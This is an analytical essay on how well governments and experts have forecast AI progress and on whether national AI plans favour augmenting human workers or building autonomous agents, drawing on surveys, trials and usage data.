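The White House's science council reported in 2016 that private-sector experts thought general AI was at least decades away. The council's own forecast covered 20 years, of which ten remain. No public model meets its definition of general AI, which covers the full range of cognitive tasks. The best model still falls short of professionals on most freelance projects, and none has met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own staff.

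The forecast would be wrong only if a single system met the council's definition before late 2036. Convincing evidence would be a system that matched professionals on nearly all of a fresh set of projects, did well at work without checkable answers, and learned a job over several months as a new employee does. The system wouldn't need a body, because the definition covers only cognitive tasks. An announcement like Jensen Huang's or a perfect score on one benchmark would not be enough.

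Even then, "very unlikely" is a probability, which a single event cannot strictly disprove. Suppose the council meant 5%, and a critic at the time said 50%. If general AI arrives before the deadline, the critic will have given that outcome ten times the probability the council did. If it does not, the council will have given that outcome 95% and the critic 50%, a ratio of only about two to one. Reaching 2036 without general AI would therefore support the council's forecast much less than an early arrival would count against it.

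### How well anyone forecasts technology

The accuracy of other forecasters offers a standard for judging governments' targets. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts about military technology in 2020 from 1990s sources, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 (wrong) to 1 (right), and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, command and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

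The scoring was generous because a technology counted if anyone in the world had tested a complete system, whether or not an army used it. Most of the scientists therefore gave full marks to the forecast of a robotic ground vehicle for scouting, the job DARPA had in mind in 1983. Kott and Perconti, who both worked for the Army's research laboratory, also left out technologies that nobody had predicted.

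Dates are much harder to predict. Kott and Perconti summarise a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, in which a forecast counted as correct only if the event came within 30% of the predicted interval, or three years either way for a ten-year forecast. About 38% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead met this standard, but only 14% of longer ones did. At that rate, a government that names a date more than ten years away will be wrong about six times out of seven.

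Japan has the longest official record. Its government has surveyed experts about every five years since 1971, asking when particular advances will arrive over the next 30 years. In *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, Yokoo (2011) reports that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had come true at least in part. The Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research body, later checked 1,596 topics from the surveys of the 1990s and 2001 and also got about 70%.

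The 70% includes topics that came true only in part, which makes a great difference. In an earlier study by the institute, 28% of the topics in the first survey had come true in full after about 20 years, compared with only 10% in the fifth survey, from 1992. By 2009 assessors had given partial credit to one of the 1992 topics, AI that mimics the brain's thought process, which suggests that partial credit was easy to get. They did not compare the predicted years with the actual ones, so the 70% is weak evidence about timing.

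Yokoo identifies a weakness in the surveys that matters for AI. Experts see one another's answers and then answer again, which moves their answers towards the middle and hides the views of the few who foresee a breakthrough. In the sixth survey, experts expected scientists to clone livestock from body cells by 2015. Scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep just after the experts had answered.

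AI researchers have also had trouble predicting when milestones will arrive. In 2016, 352 of them estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the answers and found that six milestones came earlier than predicted and six came later, which is about as good as anyone could hope. A new panel answered the same questions in summer 2022 and did far worse, with nine milestones arriving earlier than predicted and none later. Three of the nine had already happened when the panel answered. ChatGPT reached another five about three months later, though the panel had expected them to take four to ten years.

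Alexander suspects that people who don't know the answer pick a number of years away that sounds reasonable, regardless of when they are asked. The 2016 panel may therefore have been partly lucky, and its longer forecasts have turned out to be inaccurate. It expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but not to prove theorems publishable in a top mathematics journal until 2066. AI now proves such theorems, 40 years ahead of that forecast, while robots still need retraining for each new household task.

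Researchers' forecasts of human-level AI barely changed for years and then moved much earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers gave even odds by 2058 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in one from 2019. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and the date fell to 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. The wording of the question made an even larger difference, as researchers in the same survey gave a date of 2116 when asked about the full automation of labour.

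People with a proven record of prediction did no better on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, including subject experts and "superforecasters", who had predicted other events unusually well. The experts gave an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%, to four AI results that later occurred, including a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters also did no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

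Short-range forecasts are a mixed success. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes one failure, in which forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. Google's Minerva scored about 50% that month. Forecasts for 2025 were much closer:

| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
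| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* is the source of these figures. The same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue growth, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

Governments have mostly been about as wrong as the experts they consulted. The White House's caution in 2016 was close to the typical researcher's, and Japan's optimism in 1981 came from a panel of specialists. DARPA is an exception, because Clinton Kelly overruled vision researchers who wanted later dates, and the researchers were closer to right. The comparison is a little unfair to governments, because forecasts are meant to be accurate, while a ministry that meets every target has probably set easy ones. China's industry ministry came close to meeting all its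 targets for 2020.

### Four explanations for the errors

Commitment to a single technical method explains the Fifth Generation project best. In Japan's surveys, a rival technology overtook the predicted one more often in computing and electronics than in other fields, which suggests that the danger is greatest there. For example, experts in 1992 expected ISDN, a digital telephone network, to connect almost every country by 2004, but the internet made it unnecessary. Yet DARPA tried several methods for vision and still failed, because none was good enough. China's planners overlooked large language models, but this did little harm because they had not staked the plan on anything else. Commitment therefore seems to affect the harm a mistake does more than the chance of making one. The risk has returned in Japan and South Korea, where most of the new money is for large foundation models.

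Targets for industry or rank cannot explain the failures of the 1980s, since both programmes had technical targets. But they do hide errors in technical expectations. China could reach its 2025 industry target without anyone learning whether its technical expectations had been too high or too low. Technical targets can also hide such errors if they measure the wrong thing, as ICOT's targets for inference speed did.

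A more serious possibility is that governments no longer control the main means of progress, because companies now own most of the computing power and employ many of the talented researchers. This explains why Britain can promise computing power for 2030 but not a frontier model to run on it, and why South Korea may struggle to staff its institute. But control does not guarantee success, since DARPA and MITI had far more control over their programmes and still missed their main goals.

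Private ownership also limits what planners can know. The best data on how much AI speeds up AI research belongs to the laboratories, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report for the think tank RAND that language models largely drafted under the researchers' direction. The opinions of company experts are not a substitute for this data, because in 2016 those experts also thought general AI was decades away.

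The remaining explanation is that the technology changes substantially before a plan is finished. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double five times during an 18-month project, a 32-fold increase. A team that started with models capable of 27-hour tasks would finish when models could do 864-hour tasks, or about five months of full-time work. Anything the team had built to compensate for the first models' weaknesses would probably be useless by then.

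The result depends on what the project is about:

| Measure | Doubling time | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon, latest trend | 3.6 months | 32-fold |
| METR's time horizon, trend reported in early 2025 | 7 months | About 6-fold |
| Length of OpenAI research task that agents complete half the time | 5 months | About 12-fold |
| Length of OpenAI research task that agents complete 80% of the time | About 2 years | Under 2-fold |

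The last two rows are rough estimates from the few percentages OpenAI has published. They suggest that a project to make agents more reliable would stay relevant much longer than one to help them with longer tasks. Extending the latest METR trend over a five-year plan would give about 100,000-fold growth in task length, which is a good reason not to extend it that far.

This explanation fits Japan's Moonshot milestones and ICOT's hardware, which an ordinary chip outperformed within about a year. It does not fit DARPA's vehicle, because the schedule called for faster technical progress than was achieved. None of the four explanations covers every case, but the mismatch in speed is the most useful for current plans because it applies even when a government has chosen the right method and measure.

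### What roadmaps achieve when they miss

Defenders of roadmaps can accept all this and reply that the dates mattered less than the people trained, institutions founded and equipment bought, which can remain useful after a target is missed. For example, the laboratory that converted DARPA's Navlab van later competed in the desert races, and founders of two leading Chinese AI companies had worked on a model at a publicly supported academy in Beijing.

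Another defence is that a shared target can help bring about what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling. The chip industry built its technology roadmaps around it, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Each company expected its rivals to keep up the pace, so it had to do the same. But the industry already knew how to make components smaller, and the companies that wrote the roadmap could carry it out themselves. A ministry that wants general AI doesn't know how to build it and would have to rely on others to do so.

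Kott and Perconti mention that some researchers think the agreement experts reach while planning is worth more than the accuracy of the forecast. Philip Treleaven said much the same of the Fifth Generation plan, although the agreement there left out neural networks.

It is very hard to show that any of these benefits would not have happened anyway. About 30 researchers moved from the Fifth Generation project to major universities. If 20 of them would have become professors without it, the project added ten professors but lost whatever the others at ICOT would have achieved in their old jobs. Nobody knows the real number or the size of that loss. The problem is worse at the national level because governments tend to write AI plans when AI is already booming, as China did.

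Better evidence is possible for single grants. Japan's 2025 humanoid competition drew 53 applications and funded 14. The council could track the teams that narrowly won funding and those that narrowly missed it to see whether the money made a difference. This would be better than counting the winners' achievements, although the groups would be small, some of the rejected teams would find other funding, and the comparison would not measure the effect of the roadmap as a whole.

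The defence is also too easy if people use it only after a programme has missed its target, because almost any programme that pays good researchers will train some people. A government could avoid this by stating at the start how many people it means to train and what equipment others will be able to use, so that missing those goals would also count as failure.

### Moving targets, frequent reviews and triggers

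One remedy for outdated plans is to revise the targets, as the South Korean agency in charge of autonomous agents intends to do. The agency would have to keep reporting results against the original target so that failures stay visible.

Frequent review is a more general remedy. Japan's NISTEP, the institute that runs the national surveys, found that topics in transport and energy came true less often than most, and concluded that larger plans need more frequent reviews. The evidence for that is thin, because cost was also a major obstacle in those fields. The case is stronger for AI because, at the latest rate, time horizons grow tenfold between annual reviews but less than twofold between quarterly ones. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI emerges in the late 2020s. Frequent surveys are at least feasible, since the Forecasting Research Institute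 questioned its expert panel in eight rounds in about a year.

Quarterly reviews take up researchers' time and favour work that shows quick results. A panel that met every three months in the 1980s would probably have cut neural network research at every meeting. Quarterly review makes more sense for a project that builds on the latest models than for a search for their replacement.

Governments can also tie decisions to measured AI capability instead of fixed dates. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for rethinking plans that assume general AI is far off: AI completing several-week software projects by itself, and AI automating more than half of AI research. With such triggers, a government doesn't have to predict how fast AI will progress.

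These targets need careful definitions. If "several weeks" means three 40-hour weeks, METR's trend would reach it around the summer of 2027, but only at a 50% success rate. A ministry that required 80% would wait longer. The share of research that AI has automated depends on which tasks count, since OpenAI's agents did far better at some kinds of work than at others. Leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years, so evaluators would have to keep writing new tests and keep some of them secret. Laboratories would also have to let outsiders see their records.

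## Augmentation or autonomy: what the plans choose and what the evidence says

Since 2024 several governments have moved away from AI that helps people with their work and towards agents and robots that do the work alone. The change is clearest in Japan, South Korea and the United States, and much weaker in Britain and Germany. China wanted both kinds of AI from the start.

| Plan | A person stays in charge | AI acts alone | Overall |
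|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1982 | Translation that people finish, systems that answer questions | Almost nothing | Mostly augmentation |
| United States, 1983 | Aids for pilots and naval staff | A land vehicle | Mixed |
| United States, 2016–2026 | Medical diagnosis, disaster recovery | Laboratories where agents run and evaluate experiments | Moving towards autonomy |
| China, 2017–2026 | Shared driving, nuclear safety platforms | Driverless vehicles, workshops without staff, agents in jobs that are hard to fill | Both throughout |
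| Japan, 2020–2026 | Avatars with a human operator | Humanoids, 10 million robots | Moving towards autonomy |
| Britain and Germany, 2021–2026 | Help with X-rays, meeting notes and care records | Near-instant planning decisions, robots that do several jobs | Mostly augmentation |
| South Korea, 2024–2026 | An AI research colleague | Agents that rarely need people, an AI scientist by 2035 | Moving towards autonomy |

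Autonomy is an old aim. In 1983 DARPA wanted a vehicle that drove itself, and in 2020 Japan's Moonshot council asked for unattended robots. The newer plans extend the aim from vehicles and dangerous places to office work, nursing and laboratory research. Even the countries that have moved furthest towards autonomy still support some augmentation. Japan's avatar programme kept all seven of its projects after its five-year review, and South Korea expects its AI scientist to work alongside researchers until about 2030.

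Budgets show the change less clearly than goals do, because governments spend most of the money on things that serve both augmentation and autonomy. South Korea's project for agents that rarely need people costs 18 billion won, about 0.4% of the 4.7 trillion won it plans to spend on a frontier model. That model could run the agents or answer a civil servant's questions. Nobody has published a split between the two purposes for the $5 billion Genesis Mission or for the £1.6 billion that UKRI plans to spend on AI, and China's plans usually have no central budget. Japan comes closest to a clear financial choice, with up to 1 trillion yen for a model meant mainly to run robots.

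### Wages, research and control

The best-known economic argument for augmentation comes from Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) argues that a worker who uses a machine is still necessary and can therefore demand a share of what the two produce. If the machine can do the whole job, the employer can refuse. Income then shifts to the owners of the machines, and political influence follows. The trap is that the people who lost out can no longer change the arrangement. Brynjolfsson adds that building machines to copy people limits what an economy can gain. For example, automating every job in ancient Greece would have given the Greeks plenty of pottery and free time, but no vaccines.

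The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb doubt that anyone can separate the two kinds of technology. You On AI Encyclopedia's *The Turing Trap* quotes their reply that "one person's substitute is another's complement". Satellite navigation, for example, replaced the street knowledge that London taxi drivers spend years memorising, but it let many other people drive for a living. Brynjolfsson accepts that the boundary is blurred but thinks the overall direction matters.

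So far, the trap has not shown up in unemployment. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, had found no relative rise in unemployment among Americans whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates. People looking for work may be affected differently. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but less hiring. Brynjolfsson's fear also concerns machines that can do nearly everything, which today's cannot. In Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model of the American economy in 2030, wages stay flat or rise when growth is up to about twice its normal rate. Knowledge workers lose out only when growth is faster than any in history.

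Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, wants governments to steer research because he thinks companies automate too much. He and Pascual Restrepo warned in *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2019) about machines that are barely better than the workers they displace. For example, if a shop replaces a cashier paid $20 an hour with a self-checkout machine that costs $19 an hour, the cashier loses the job and the shop saves only $1 an hour.

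Taxes can make a machine profitable even when it uses more resources than the worker it replaces. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the United States taxed labour at 25% or more, but equipment and software at about 5%. At those rates, the cashier who costs $20 before tax costs the shop $25, while a machine that costs $22 before tax costs $23.10, so the shop will buy the machine.

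Acemoglu's model for steering is renewable energy, where public support redirected research towards a field the market had neglected. The comparison is weaker for AI than for most technologies because a company can turn an assistant into an agent by changing a few settings, whereas solar technology can't be converted to fossil fuel use. The argument for taxing labour and software more equally avoids this problem, since a government can do that without knowing which research will help workers.

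Augmentation is also supposed to be safer because a person can stop a mistake before it does harm, but this only works if the person has time to look. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Staff have begun building tools to monitor the agents instead, which is a looser form of human control than reading the work.

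Delegating work may also erode the skills that supervisors need. In notes on an earlier study of the company's staff, *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, engineers describe taking on unfamiliar kinds of work while losing some of their deeper expertise. If this happens widely, human supervision will provide less protection over time.

### Shortages, speed and the human bottleneck

Japan's case for autonomy is that there will be too few workers for machines to assist. This argument is stronger the larger the shortage. If a care home needs ten nurses and can hire seven, better tools would have to raise each nurse's output by 43%, which is difficult but conceivable. If it can hire only three, each would have to do the work of more than three people, and tools are unlikely to make that possible. A shortage is also a reason to help more people work, as Japan's avatars are meant to do for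 those who cannot easily leave home. Robots that need retraining for every new task will not fill the gap soon.

A person can steer a machine from a safe distance, as the American army did with its bomb disposal robots, so danger is a weaker reason for autonomy than it seems. Speed is a better reason, because some machines have to act before a person can respond. A radio signal takes at least three minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to avoid rocks by itself, and a power grid has to disconnect a faulty line before any operator could react. People can still write the rules beforehand and examine the results afterwards. That is adequate for a grid, where engineers know most of the possible faults, but less adequate for a battlefield.

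In offices, the usual argument is that people slow the machines down. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, on the French site Developpez.com, covers a study in which coding agents greatly increased the amount of code but not of finished software. Requests for review nearly doubled, and review times rose by 49%. If the longer review times reflect more work and not just more waiting, total reviewing hours almost tripled. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, calls review the next bottleneck.

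Removing the reviewers would speed up the work only if the code were good enough without them. Otherwise somebody would have to find the same mistakes later, when customers are already using the software. A bottleneck can also be where a person adds the most value. In *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), McCrory told Axios that Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks people give it, which makes human direction more valuable there. Slow reviewers do not seem to have cancelled the gains at Anthropic, where Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools.

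### People and AI against either alone

Experiments can show whether a person and an AI do better together than apart. The standard summary used to be *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of over 100 studies, most of them about systems older than today's language models. The review found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when the person was the stronger partner and reduce it when the AI was.

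Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, combining 1,955 results from 420 papers. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group.

- *Against people alone*, the combinations won by 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI beats about 70% of people without it.
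- *Against the better of the two alone*, they lost by 0.35. The average combination beats only about 36% of the results that the better performer achieves alone.

These findings are compatible, as an invented example shows:

| | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Against the person | Against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is stronger | 60 | 90 | 80 | +20 | −10 |
| Person is stronger | 80 | 70 | 84 | +4 | +4 |

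In the first row, the AI helped the person a great deal, but the person made the AI's answers worse, perhaps by overruling good ones. More tasks will follow this pattern as models improve. This complicates the case for augmentation, because Engelbart's definition calls for a trial that compares people who have the tool with people who don't. Such a trial would show that the tool helped, but not that the AI did better alone.

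The average is still weaker evidence against human involvement than it appears. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a comparison with the AI working alone, and researchers may be more likely to include that comparison when they expect the AI to do well. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the data, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. The studies do not cover long-term effects on skills or organisations.

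Combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work, for instance by handling different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is a correlation, but interviews with companies are consistent with it. Anthropic found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI, not just adding it to existing ones.

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening is a good example of work divided between software and radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports the full results. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, software rated the risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read most scans and two read the riskiest.

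Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the ordinary group, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, though that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown 44% less reading work, according to a report on the trial by the site ecancer (January 2026).

This is some of the strongest evidence for augmentation, because the trial was large, randomised and run in real clinics. Yet the software helped the first radiologist and largely replaced the second, as Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb would expect. The trial had no group in which the software read scans alone, so it did not test whether the remaining radiologist improved on the software's own readings.

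Trials with software developers have been less conclusive. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR gave 16 developers 246 tasks on projects they knew well and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster. When METR tried again with newer tools, returning developers were about 18% faster with AI, with a margin of error from 38% faster to 9% slower. The true benefit was probably larger, since many of the keenest AI users refused to take part. The developers' mistaken belief in the first trial is a reason to be cautious about any survey in which people estimate their own gains.

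### How much people hand over

The most detailed public data on delegation comes from Anthropic, which sells the product it is measuring. In its first usage index, Anthropic classed 57% of Claude use as augmentation and 43% as automation, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). A year later, Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation had risen slightly in its chat service. It also found that automation had fallen sharply among customers who connect their own software to the model, although coding work was moving from chat to that more automated channel.

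The categories are less precise than their names suggest. Anthropic counts a conversation as automated if the user gives an instruction and takes the result, but also if the user keeps sending the work back for changes. If someone asks for an email and then for a more casual version, the conversation counts as automated even though the user is judging every draft.

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a comparison of its chat products and Claude Code, which is built for agents. People ask for similar blog posts in both, but the typical conversation that produces one in the chat products has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session has a single human prompt.

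In the March data, people who had used Claude for at least six months gave it fewer outright orders and worked through more drafts with it than newer users did, so experience does not necessarily lead people to delegate more. Their conversations were also about four percentage points more likely to succeed, after adjusting for differences in task, model and country. They may have learned to collaborate better, or people who got poor results may have stopped using it.

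The June report also included a survey of about 9,700 users. Those who delegated most to AI were the most hopeful about their pay and job security, and reported learning as much as everyone else. Just over half of all respondents hoped for meaningful work with AI in ten years' time, and just over half hoped AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs, so many evidently wanted both. The sample was 88% non-female and overrepresented programmers and managers, so it is weak evidence of how cashiers or care workers feel.

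### One model, two uses

The choice between augmentation and autonomy is unstable because the same model can be used for either. A company can turn an assistant into an agent without a new model by connecting the existing one to software tools, letting it continue without waiting for a reply, and removing the step where a person approves the result.

In its comparison, Anthropic rated each session from 1 to 5 on how much it left to Claude's judgement, and Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher than chat. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same kinds of task. A gap of 0.26 points remained when both products ran on the same class of model, so the product accounted for more of the gap than the model did.

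How much of Google's programming AI has taken over depends on whether one counts the code it writes or the changes it makes without human involvement. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI generated 75% of the company's new code by 2026, up from 25% in October 2024, and that developers then reviewed it. In October 2026, Decrypt reported that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, which leaves only about an eighth to AI alone. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) similarly describes some parts of AI research as increasingly automated, with people still involved.

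AI systems that assist people also produce data for training systems that work alone. Each time a radiologist corrects a reading or an operator guides an avatar's hand, the developer can record a training example. Conversely, a hospital could buy an ultrasound agent designed to work alone and use it for second opinions. A government that funds one kind of AI is therefore also funding much of the other, whatever its plan calls the programme.

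### What governments can steer

Governments have more influence over how people use models than over what the models can do. Procurement is the most direct way to influence use, at least in public services, but it doesn't bind private employers. A health service that buys software for millions of scans can require a doctor to read every scan, or allow the software to clear the normal ones. It can also pay suppliers for cancers found instead of staff hours saved.

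Evaluation measures affect what developers try to improve. South Korea's 10% intervention target, for example, rewards agents that ask for help less often. A ministry could require each team to report the mistakes that people caught and missed. It could also fund trials that compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two working together. Without the AI-only group, the trials couldn't show whether adding a person improves or worsens the result.

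*Funding calls* have the most effect when they support work close to the application. Funding a general model helps both assistants and agents, whereas funding a tool that shows a reviewer which parts of an agent's work are doubtful mainly helps the reviewer. Companies may neglect such tools if customers prefer products that reduce the working hours they pay for. A ministry could also fund experiments on how to divide a task, because the evidence that division helps is so far only correlational.

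Liability determines whether the person nominally in charge has real control. If the law holds the doctor who signs a report liable for every error in it, a hospital can let software do nearly all the work and keep a doctor mainly to take the blame. If the software's maker shares the liability, it has a reason to help the doctor catch mistakes. A legislature could go further and make the maker fully liable wherever nobody checks the software's output. Companies would then tend to remove people only where the software was reliable enough to insure.
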